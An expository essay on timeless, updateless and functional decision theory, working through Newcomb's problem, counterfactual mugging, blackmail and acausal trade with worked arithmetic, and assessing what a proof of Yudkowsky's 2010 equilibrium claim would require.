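# Timeless decision theory on acausal trade and threats, and what remains unproved

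## The 2010 claim and the background it needs

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice for situations in which other agents can predict what the chooser will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed it. In July 2010 he wrote that there is an "obvious equilibrium" in which one engages in every positive acausal trade and ignores every attempt at acausal blackmail. In an acausal trade, two parties who have no contact each do something for the other, because each predicts that the other will do likewise. In acausal blackmail, the victim gives in to a threat that nobody has sent, because the victim has worked out what the blackmailer would do to someone who refused. An equilibrium, in game theory, is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player does better by changing only their own. Yudkowsky added that a formal proof would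 have to wait for "a better worked-out version of TDT".

Yudkowsky wrote this in an angry forum comment. A LessWrong user named Roko had argued that a benevolent superintelligent AI might, once it existed, punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Roko meant this as a reason against building that kind of AI. Yudkowsky scolded him, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. According to the Alignment Forum's page on the affair, which reprints the comment, other users generally rejected Roko's argument too. In most of the comment, Yudkowsky advises readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, and to leave any acausal trade worth making to a future AI that people can trust. He offered this advice as what to do until the proof arrived. The remark about the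 equilibrium takes up a sentence and a half, with no definitions or derivation.

The wording could mean only that an equilibrium of this kind exists or, more strongly, that agents following TDT will actually behave this way. Yudkowsky seems to have held the stronger view, at least later on. According to the wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account of the affair, he later wrote that his decision theories "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats", and threats about threats as well. This restated the claim, again without a proof. The Alignment Forum page adds that nobody had formally shown that such agents do give in to blackmail either, which critics of the claim tend to omit.

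### Newcomb's problem

TDT is a response to a long dispute between two older theories, and the dispute starts from a shared outline. To choose rationally, take each available act, list the outcomes it might have, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability if the agent does the act, and add up. Then do the act with the highest total. In symbols, with *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and *U* for its value (its "utility"):

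EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) attribute the whole disagreement between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to how each interprets the word "if". EDT interprets it as ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*), which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent has done *a*. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that she would be happiest to learn she had done. CDT counts only what the act would cause, so a CDT agent imagines changing her act and everything causally downstream of it while holding the rest of the world fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise distinguishes CDT by its requirement that outcomes depend on the act causally, not just evidentially.

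The two readings can give different answers even in a trivial case. Suppose a sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. If we instead ask what would happen if she took the $1, the answer is that she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100. The two questions usually have the same answer, so it took an odd puzzle to make the difference matter.

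Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B and gone away. She put the million in if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

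An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction, and calculates:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. With these prizes, one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A CDT agent calculates differently. Nothing she does now can change whether the million is in box B, so she treats the probability that it is there as a fixed number, *p*. Taking only box B gives her an expected *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both gives her that amount plus $1,000. She therefore takes both, whatever the value of *p*. The predictor has nearly always foreseen this and left box B empty, so she nearly always gets only $1,000.

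Philosophers have never settled which agent is right. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one. The usual defence of taking both is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so a rational agent's poor result doesn't count against her. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how she decides it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. That seems a fair reply to this defence, although it does not address the causal argument for taking both. It also explains why this puzzle underlies the 2010 claim. A blackmailer who can predict people is in the predictor's position, because what he does in advance depends on what he expects his victim to do.

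CDT does badly here, but the standard argument against adopting EDT instead is a medical case known as the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up the pleasure without reducing her chance of cancer. Some refined versions of EDT let her smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot decide between CDT and EDT.

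Yudkowsky addressed this by asking which contracts a CDT agent would sign in advance. Before the prediction, she would sign a contract binding her to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would refuse a contract binding her not to smoke, because signing would do nothing for her health. The cases differ because only the predictor models her reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that accounts for this difference without any contract, so that the same agent takes one box and also smokes.

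### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's predictor is a strange figure with no goals of her own. The same structure appears between two ordinary players once they reason alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or to defect; each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. "One-shot" means that they play once, so neither can punish or reward the other later. Yudkowsky and Soares give the version in which the agent plays against a perfect psychological twin in another room, with no communication. The agent's own winnings are:

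| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. The CDT agent reasons, as before, that her choice has no effect on her twin and that defecting adds $1,000 in either column, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way and defects too, so they get $1,000 each when they could have had a million each.

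Both players know that they will make the same move, so the only possible results are the ones on the table's diagonal, $1,000,000 or $1,000. The CDT agent goes wrong by comparing her options within a column, as if her twin's move could stay the same while hers changed. According to the Alignment Forum page, CDT tacitly assumes that the two choices are independent, and it can represent a correlation between them only where one decision causes the other.

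An EDT agent cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be good news. A TDT agent also cooperates, but because she chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs, and her twin runs the same one. This cooperation requires that both players follow TDT, and that both know this about each other, know that the other knows it, and so on. Copies meet this condition by stipulation, but it is hard for anyone else to meet.

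### Trades and threats without contact

The 2010 claim concerns agents who are not copies. According to LessWrong's page on acausal trade, the parties need not be identical or even similar, but they do need some ability to predict each other. They may want quite different things, and in the extreme case neither has any direct evidence that the other exists.

Suppose Anna and Ben, cousins who will never meet again, inherit a piano and a boat from their aunt. Anna gets the piano and Ben gets the boat, but each object is worth $200 to the cousin who inherits it and $2,000 to the other. They must decide at the same time, without talking, whether to sign their object over to the other. If both sign, each ends up with something worth $2,000. If neither signs, each has $200. If only one signs, that cousin has $0 and the other has $2,200. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two CDT agents would both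 keep what they have. But if Anna and Ben know each other's way of thinking well enough to predict each other, Anna can sign because she expects Ben to sign for the same reason. Ben gains nothing by planning to back out at the last minute, since a good prediction of Ben would include the plan.

An acausal threat relies on the same kind of prediction. For example, a restaurant critic eats an $80 dinner at a café on the night before he retires. A savage review would cost the café $2,000 in lost business, and writing it would take him an evening that he values at $50. He liked the food, but he is the sort of person who would write the review if he had to pay for his dinner and wouldn't if he ate free. He never mentions this. The owner knows him well enough to predict it and doesn't charge him.

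The critic's threat works only if he is not a CDT agent. Once the bill has come, the review cannot change the owner's decision to charge him, so a CDT critic would pay and leave without writing it. An owner who knew he followed CDT would therefore charge him. The Alignment Forum page makes the same point with two agents separated in time. Alice knows the exact program of Bob, who does not exist yet. Bob will produce things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she hasn't. If Bob follows CDT, the scheme fails, because by the time he acts her decision is already in the past and rewarding or punishing her is a waste. If he follows TDT, he can treat his own decision as linked to the one Alice makes when she works through his program, and the scheme seems to work.

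The claim has two halves because the ability that lets Anna and Ben trade also lets the critic threaten. In both cases, someone can accept a loss because another person has predicted that they will. A theory that gained from trades but lost as much to threats would be little better than CDT. Yudkowsky claimed that an agent can gain from the trades without losing to the threats.

### What a proof would need

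A proof of the claim has four parts, and they call for rather different kinds of work.

1. *A fully defined decision rule.* Nobody can prove what TDT agents do without an exact account of what a TDT agent is. In his own long paper on the theory, Yudkowsky put off the formal presentation of the algorithm, a gap that *Roko's basilisk* makes much of. The Alignment Forum page concedes that updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's successor to TDT, is not fully formalized either. For functional decision theory, Yudkowsky's later version, the missing piece has a name. The agent must ask what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such a thing.

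2. *A definition that separates threats from offers.* The agent is to accept one and refuse the other, so it has to tell them apart. Change the café story so that the critic hated the food and would have written the review anyway. The owner's options look just as they did before: lose $80 and get no review, or charge him and lose $2,000. Yet now the critic is offering, somewhat shabbily, to hold back a review that was coming in any case. The difference lies in what he would have done if no deal had been possible, and this is often hard to pin down.

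3. *A proof that the equilibrium exists.* In the original café story this takes two lines. Let the owner always charge and let the critic never write out of spite. If she alone changes, she loses $80 for nothing, and if he alone changes, he loses his evening for nothing. But Yudkowsky wrote of all positive trades and all blackmail. A general proof has to cover agents who face many possible partners and blackmailers at once, and who need a single policy that says yes to Anna and no to the critic. According to the Alignment Forum page, nobody had formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, let alone shown that one exists.

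4. *A reason why agents would reach this equilibrium and not another.* The weaker reading of the claim can do without this part, but the stronger one cannot. The café has a second equilibrium, in which the critic writes whenever he has to pay and the owner always tears up the bill. She would lose $2,000 to save $80 by changing alone, and he already eats free, so he has nothing to gain. Trades raise a similar difficulty wherever the parties could split the benefit in several ways, and the introductory post *Acausal trade* sets the division of gains aside altogether. The Alignment Forum page does suggest why agents might end up refusing: someone who has credibly committed never to pay will attract fewer blackmailers. It also grants that an agent able to bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a costly threat, and a critic who has done so before the owner makes up her mind has the same argument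 on his side.

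## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory choose

Any proof about TDT agents must start from the rule they use to choose. Yudkowsky and Dai each posted a rule in August 2009, within a week of each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares published another in 2017. All three keep the standard outline of expected utility. An agent who follows one of these theories imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion and varies whatever depends on that conclusion, including other people's predictions of it, whereas a CDT agent varies only her act and its effects.

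### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky built TDT on the causal graphs developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a graph every variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Each node's value is a fixed function of the nodes that point to it and a random factor of its own, which is independent of the other nodes' random factors. To work out what would happen if a variable took a certain value, one cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets it to that value and recomputes everything downstream. This is called surgery, and CDT performs it on the node for the agent's physical act.

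In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that ordinary causal graphs miss the correlation between two machines doing the same calculation. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows everything about the hardware of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. She gives a 50% chance each to 669,186 and 669,168. On an ordinary graph, the two screens are independent once she knows the hardware, so the chance that both show 669,186 should be 25%. But she is sure that the screens will agree, so the chance should be 50%.

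Yudkowsky adds a node to the graph for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each screen. The observer can know everything about the machines and still be uncertain about this node. Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about arithmetic behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, so the graph can represent it as one. He doesn't claim that numbers physically affect the machines.

He then does the same for the agent's own decision. Andy is a person who runs as software, so it is possible to copy him exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor in Newcomb's problem copies him, puts the copy through the choice between the boxes, and places the million in box B only if the copy takes box B alone. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. The graph has these arrows:

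- from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- from the output of Andy's computation to the same two choices
- from the copy's choice to the contents of box B
- from the contents of box B and Andy's choice to his winnings

The node for the output of Andy's computation is the one that CDT lacks. TDT performs its surgery there. Yudkowsky's summary of the theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula. For actions *A* and outcomes *O*, choose the *A* that maximises

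Σ U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", and surgery on the graph determines what would follow. "This computation" refers to the calculation the agent is carrying out. The self-reference is harmless because she needs only a label for her own output, and she can reason about what depends on that label before she knows its value.

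To evaluate taking one box, Andy sets the output node to "only B". The copy then also took only B, so box B holds the million and Andy gets $1,000,000. To evaluate taking both, he sets the node to "both". The copy then took both, so box B is empty and he gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box. This reasoning doesn't require backward causation, since no arrow runs from the choice at 8 a.m. to box B. If he had set the node for that choice instead of the output node, the contents of box B would have stayed fixed and he would have taken both.

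Yudkowsky also uses the graph to criticise CDT. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched the predictor play a thousand games without an error. When the next player takes only box B, Bob correctly expects her to find a million dollars in it. When his own turn comes, he ignores the connection between choice and contents that he used to predict her result. He imagines taking only box B and finding it empty, which would require one computation to give two different outputs. This is a good objection to Bob's picture of the world, but it doesn't settle what he should do. Yudkowsky says that a person could accept the graph, use it for all her probabilities and still not choose by the timeless rule.

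Most predictors don't run exact copies of the agent's computation. Yudkowsky argues that a prediction needn't repeat every step of the reasoning it predicts, just as the young Gauss could find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the shortcut provably gives the agent's own answer, one node can represent both the agent's computation and the prediction. If the shortcut is only reliable, he draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Andy's calculation then gives the same totals as an EDT agent's, and he still takes one box. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubts that causal graphs represent relations between mathematical facts well. His doubt matters for the 2010 claim because trading partners and blackmailers will mostly be imperfect predictors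 like this one.

In the smoking lesion case, no arrow runs from the agent's output to the lesion, so the surgery does not change her chance of cancer. A TDT agent therefore smokes, without needing a contract.

In July 2009, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky wrote that the rule worked only where the other party's behaviour depends solely on the agent's own choice. Newcomb's predictor fits that description, and so does a twin, by symmetry. But another agent may cooperate only with people whose cooperation depends on hers, while their cooperation depends on how hers depends on theirs, and so on. He didn't know how to stop this regress outside symmetrical cases.

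A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gave an example of this gap. Two TDT programs and one program chosen by the reader play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each program knows which programs were entered but not which one it faces. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. If the reader enters a CDT program, which defects, each TDT program has an even chance of facing it or the other TDT program. Cooperating is then worth 2.5 to a TDT program and defecting 1, so it cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6. A TDT program in its place would have got 5, so a designer who follows TDT would enter a CDT program. A reply in the thread said the case could count as outside TDT's scope, because the TDT programs respond to how the entrant's decision depends on theirs as well as to the decision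 itself. Restricting the scope this way removes the counterexample, but it also excludes much of what happens when two strategic agents predict each other.

### A coin that has already landed

*Problems I Can't Solve* contains another difficulty, one with only a single strategic choice in it. Yudkowsky first credited the case to the philosopher Gary Drescher and then corrected this to Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor. It has become known as counterfactual mugging. A predictor, known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she will pay the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 had it landed heads. If it lands heads, she will ask for the $100. She tells the agent all this, adds that the coin has landed heads, and asks for the money. (Yudkowsky's version has $1,000 and $1,000,000.)

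Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After a losing toss, the agent can no longer receive the $10,000, so paying just loses $100.

The timeless formula conditions on the rest of the universe, which includes the coin. The agent can still perform surgery on her output and change the prediction, but on heads the prediction earns her nothing, so the formula values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. Yudkowsky thought that she should pay, because an agent who expected such offers and could rewrite herself would become the sort who pays. He could argue this informally but had no general rule that produced the answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if she didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though she did know, but he had no way to express this formally.

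### Updateless decision theory

Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared a few weeks later and supplied such a rule. It dispenses with causal graphs. The agent is a program with source code *S*. It receives an input *X*, a string that holds all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output *Y*. The programmer equips *S* with

- a list of world programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which the real world might be, and some of which call *S* at some point as they run;
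- a utility function *U* over the ways in which the whole list might run, written ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is a full history of P₁ running, and so on;
- a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes a possible output *Y* and gives probabilities for how the world programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*.

On receiving *X*, the agent considers every possible *Y* and returns the one that maximises

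Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

The choice affects any world program that calls *S* with this input. It also affects a program that calls a differently written routine whose output must match that of *S*, such as a predictor's model of the agent or a twin. Dai calls these effects the logical consequences of the choice.

The agent uses the input *X* only to pick out the calls she is answering. The theory is "updateless" in the sense that she never uses *X* to rule out world programs or to raise the probabilities of the rest.

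Dai wrote counterfactual mugging out as a short program with the coin as its argument. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls *S* with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if *S* gives the money. If the coin is tails, it calls the predictor, who works out what *S* would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is that *S* would give. With a perfect predictor, and utility equal to the final balance, the results are:

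| Output of *S* on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So the agent gives, even though she has learned from the input "heads" how the coin landed. The run in which it lands tails keeps its weight of one half, because no step in the procedure reduces it. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Giving is the better choice as long as it raises the probability of receiving the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

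Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent still takes account of evidence. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. Her input is the record of the draws so far. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, as it is in ordinary statistics. She reaches it without updating, because the input "one red so far" occurs only in runs where the first ball was red, and her answer to it doesn't affect the other runs. Updateless and ordinary reasoning differ only where an answer in one situation affects what happens in another, and predictors create this kind of connection.

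Dai listed as open problems how to handle uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate anyone's actual preferences into preferences about programs. His design uses the intuition subroutine in place of a solution to the first, and he called its use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. The design was still an outline, but it gave a reason for the agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted six days later, concedes that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems.

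### Choosing a whole policy

The 2009 design has a flaw that shows up when one program acts in two places. Suppose a city runs the same dispatch program at its northern and southern ambulance stations. Each station has one vehicle, and there are emergencies on Bridge Street and Mill Lane. The ambulances save two people if they go to different emergencies, but only one if they go to the same emergency. The stations can't communicate, and their inputs differ only in the word "north" or "south".

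The northern copy has to work out what follows if *S* returns "Bridge Street" on the input "north". That depends on what *S* returns on "south", which this calculation can't settle. If the mathematical intuition gives even odds, both streets are worth 1.5 lives. The copy needs some way to break the tie, say alphabetical order, and sends its ambulance to Bridge Street. The southern copy runs the same code and breaks the same tie the same way, so both ambulances go to Bridge Street and none goes to Mill Lane. A more accurate intuition wouldn't obviously help, because to predict the other copy's answer it would have to work out how that copy predicts this one's.

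In February 2010 Dai posted a revision, now usually called UDT1.1, under the title *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The revised agent first chooses a policy, a complete table with an output for every input, and then looks up the entry for the input she has received. The dispatch program compares four policies. The two that send both vehicles to one street save one person, and the two that split them save two. The best two still tie, but the tie is now between whole tables, so both copies settle it alphabetically in favour of "north to Bridge Street, south to Mill Lane", and each follows its own line. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* sketches a similar idea, in which the agent asks what her creator would have entered for this input in a lookup table covering every situation she might meet.

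With *m* possible outputs and *n* possible inputs there are *mⁿ* policies, so nobody could compare them all for an agent with realistic senses. Defining the best choice by this comparison still solves the dispatch problem, though. The definition also suits an agent with many potential partners and blackmailers, who needs her answers to all of them to be compatible.

### Functional decision theory

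Yudkowsky returned to causal graphs when he and Soares wrote up functional decision theory (FDT). The formula is easiest to read next to the one for CDT. Let *P* be the agent's beliefs, *G* her graph of what depends on what, *x* her observations and *V* the value of the outcome. *E* stands for the expected value, and *do* for surgery. Each agent picks the action *a* that maximises her expression:

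CDT: *E*(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: *E*(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Yudkowsky and Soares point out two differences between CDT and FDT. The CDT agent performs surgery on her physical act, while the FDT agent, like the TDT agent, performs it on the output of her decision procedure. The CDT agent also conditions on her observation *x*, whereas in the FDT expression *x* appears only in the name of the node. A new observation therefore changes which output the FDT agent sets, but not the probabilities of past events. FDT takes this treatment of observations from Dai's UDT and applies it to a graph.

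The published formula selects a single action for the current observation, as Dai's first design did. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects whole policies. The two versions give the same results on the problems in their paper but differ in certain cases with several agents. They also take the graph as given, since nobody has a general method for finding what depends on a computation's output. Dai's design leaves this task to the mathematical intuition.

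A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how decision theories handle evidence. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave behind the $1,000 in box A. When CDT and EDT agents see that both boxes are full, they compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, and they take both.

The FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "full", without assuming that she will see it. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that anyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000. If her output on "full" is to take one box, she has a 99% chance of the million and a 1% chance of $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If her output is to take both, she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an expected $11,000. She therefore takes one box, even though she can see the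 $1,000 she is leaving behind.

Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that 99 in 100 agents inclined to take both boxes will never see a full box B. They are right that agents inclined to take only box B tend to end up richer, but a critic can accept this and still insist that the agent in front of the full box isn't choosing whether to be there. The disagreement is over whether a theory of rational choice should assess the act in the situation at hand or the procedure that produces acts across all the situations where someone might predict them.

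They add that the case has the same structure as an older one, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she is very good at spotting lies. A CDT agent would have no reason to pay once in town. The driver can tell this in advance, so she leaves him in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she takes him to town.

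### Two ways in which the theories differ

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two questions that run together in the original papers. One is how the agent connects her choice with the world. She may treat it as evidence (evidential), as a physical cause (causal), or as something on which other computations logically depend (functional). The other is whether she chooses an act in the light of what she has observed (updateful) or a rule for responding to observations, without conditioning on any of them (updateless). Three answers to one and two to the other make six theories, which behave as follows:

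| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the updateless CDT row, the agent chooses a rule rather than an act. She can take one box on ordinary causal grounds, because her rule physically affects the prediction. But her choice of rule has no physical effect on her twin's, so she defects. Updatelessness is therefore enough to deal with a predictor who studies the agent, but cooperation between two parties who merely reason alike requires an evidential or logical connection. So in the 2010 claim, trade depends mainly on the connection between the parties,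 while resistance to threats depends mainly on updatelessness.

FDT is updateless and functional. MacDermott and colleagues think Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because the two seem to share a notion of dependence. They also suggest that updateless EDT would probably be an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, and its recommendations seem to differ from FDT's only in problems that philosophers already consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

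They don't mention TDT. Of their six positions, updateful FDT is the closest to it, and they believe that position is new to the literature. It matches what Yudkowsky said about counterfactual mugging, where an agent who knows how the coin landed doesn't pay. It fits his other claims less well. He listed Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, but an updateful FDT agent takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If that case really is the hitchhiker in another form, she also refuses to pay the driver.

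The phrase "rest of universe" in Yudkowsky's formula is unclear. The hitchhiker's arrival in town depends on the output of his computation, because the driver read it in his face. If surgery on that output also recomputes his arrival, refusing to pay means dying in the desert, so he pays. The coin in counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on anything the agent computes, so it stays as she saw it. On this reading, a TDT agent disregards observations that her own output helped bring about and keeps all others. This would account for everything Yudkowsky claimed in 2009, but his formula doesn't state it.

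### When the threat has already arrived

A victim usually has to decide after the demand has arrived, when it seems too late to discourage it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving her letter. The victim has now received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

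CDT and EDT agents compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends them letters. An FDT agent asks what her decision procedure should return on the input "letter". If it returns "pay", the letter is almost certain to come and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the letter almost certainly never comes and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after the letter arrives. If the blackmailer were a perfect predictor, an agent who refuses would never receive the letter, which makes refusing seem to risk little.

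Refusing looks more expensive once the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose she misjudges one in 10,000 payers and one in 10,000 refusers. A policy of refusing then costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs $999.90, so an FDT or UDT agent refuses. Such an agent will still occasionally receive a letter. The agent can then tell that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost the full million.

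Like the coin that landed heads, the blackmailer's mistake is a chance event that the agent's output did nothing to bring about, and the agent knows how it turned out. An agent who conditions on the mistake will pay, and so will a TDT agent, even on the generous reading that lets her pay the driver. But if victims pay whenever they conclude that the blackmailer has misjudged them, the blackmailer hasn't misjudged them, and the letters are worth sending. An updateless agent avoids this by giving the unlucky case no more weight than it had at the outset, and she loses the million when that case occurs.

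The same arithmetic can also favour paying. If the blackmailer follows the rule described but misjudges more than about one person in 1,000, the rare disasters outweigh the savings from refusing. When she is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990. An FDT agent would therefore pay her, though it would refuse a blackmailer who is almost never wrong.

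## Trade between agents that cannot communicate

Whether an FDT agent pays a blackmailer depends on how well the blackmailer can predict her. Trade also depends on prediction, but each party has to predict the other. Anna and Ben, the cousins who each inherited what the other wanted, would trade in four steps. Anna first models how Ben makes decisions. She then works out that he wants her piano. Next, she predicts whether his signing over the boat depends on her signing over the piano. Finally, she signs if the dependence is strong enough to justify giving up the piano. Ben goes through the same steps, modeling Anna.

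Predicting dependence is the hard part. Anna may be confident that Ben will sign and still have no reason to sign herself, because he might be generous enough to sign whatever she did. She has to know whether he would still sign if she were the sort of person who keeps the piano.

### When giving is worth the cost

Suppose that giving costs an agent *c* and that receiving is worth *b* to her. Let *p₁* be the probability that the other party gives if she gives, and *p₀* the probability that he gives if she doesn't. Giving has an expected value of *b* × *p₁* − *c*, and withholding has an expected value of *b* × *p₀*. She should therefore give when

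*p₁* − *p₀* > *c* / *b*

If an agent loses 1 by giving and gains 5 by receiving, she should give only if her giving raises the probability that the other agent gives by more than 0.2. Anna would give up an object worth $200 to her for one worth $2,000, so she needs a rise of more than 0.1. A player facing her twin in the prisoner's dilemma needs a rise of only 0.001, and with a perfect twin the rise is 1.

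The theories disagree about what counts as raising the probability. Without contact, a gift has no effect on the other agent, so a CDT agent always treats *p₁* and *p₀* as equal and never gives.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, an agent who follows EDT, TDT or FDT would treat four kinds of partner as follows:

| Partner | *p₁* | *p₀* | Value of giving | Value of withholding | Better choice |
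|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | withhold |
| Always gives | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | withhold |
| Gives if he predicts a gift, right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | give |
| Gives if he predicts a gift, right 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 2.25 | withhold |

The partner who always defects might be a CDT agent. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, points out that helping such an agent is foolish because he won't return the favour. The partner who always gives also gets nothing, because he would give anyway. If a partner gives only when he predicts a gift, and predicts correctly with probability *r*, giving to him raises the probability that he gives by 2*r* − 1. With these payoffs, giving is worthwhile only if he is right more than 60% of the time.

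An agent will rarely know which kind of partner she has. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is the 90% predictor, and that otherwise he always gives or always defects. Giving then raises the probability that he gives by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she should give. At 20%, the increase is only 0.16, so she should withhold. The split between partners who always give and those who always defect doesn't matter, because neither responds to what she does.

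In the table, the predictor's rule is simply assumed. A real partner would apply the same test to her, so whether she gives would depend on whether he gives, and vice versa. There are proofs that programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate despite this circularity, but whether other agents can is a matter of judgement.

### Partners who may not exist

In the most extreme form of acausal trade, an agent has no evidence that her partner exists. Armstrong examined this case in a 2017 series of posts, *Acausal trade*. He imagines a set of rooms, each of which may contain an agent. The agents never meet, and each acts only in her own room, where she can give up some utility to raise someone else's. He excludes infinite universes and assumes that a fair deal benefits both sides equally.

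In an example with two rooms, an agent in one room can raise the utility of an agent in the other by giving up some of her own. Once she has raised it by *x*, she must give up *x* per unit to raise it further. If both agents certainly exist, each unit she gives comes with a unit from the other agent, so she should continue until she would have to give up 1 for the next unit. By then she has given up ∫₀¹ *x* d*x* = ½ and received 1, a gain of ½.

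Now suppose that each agent assigns only probability *q* to the other's existence. Each unit an agent gives then brings it *q* units on average, so it stops giving at *x* = *q*, at a loss of *q*²/2. It receives *q* units if the other agent exists, or *q*² on average, so its expected net gain is *q*²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists | Amount each gives | Cost of giving | Average received | Expected gain |
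|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

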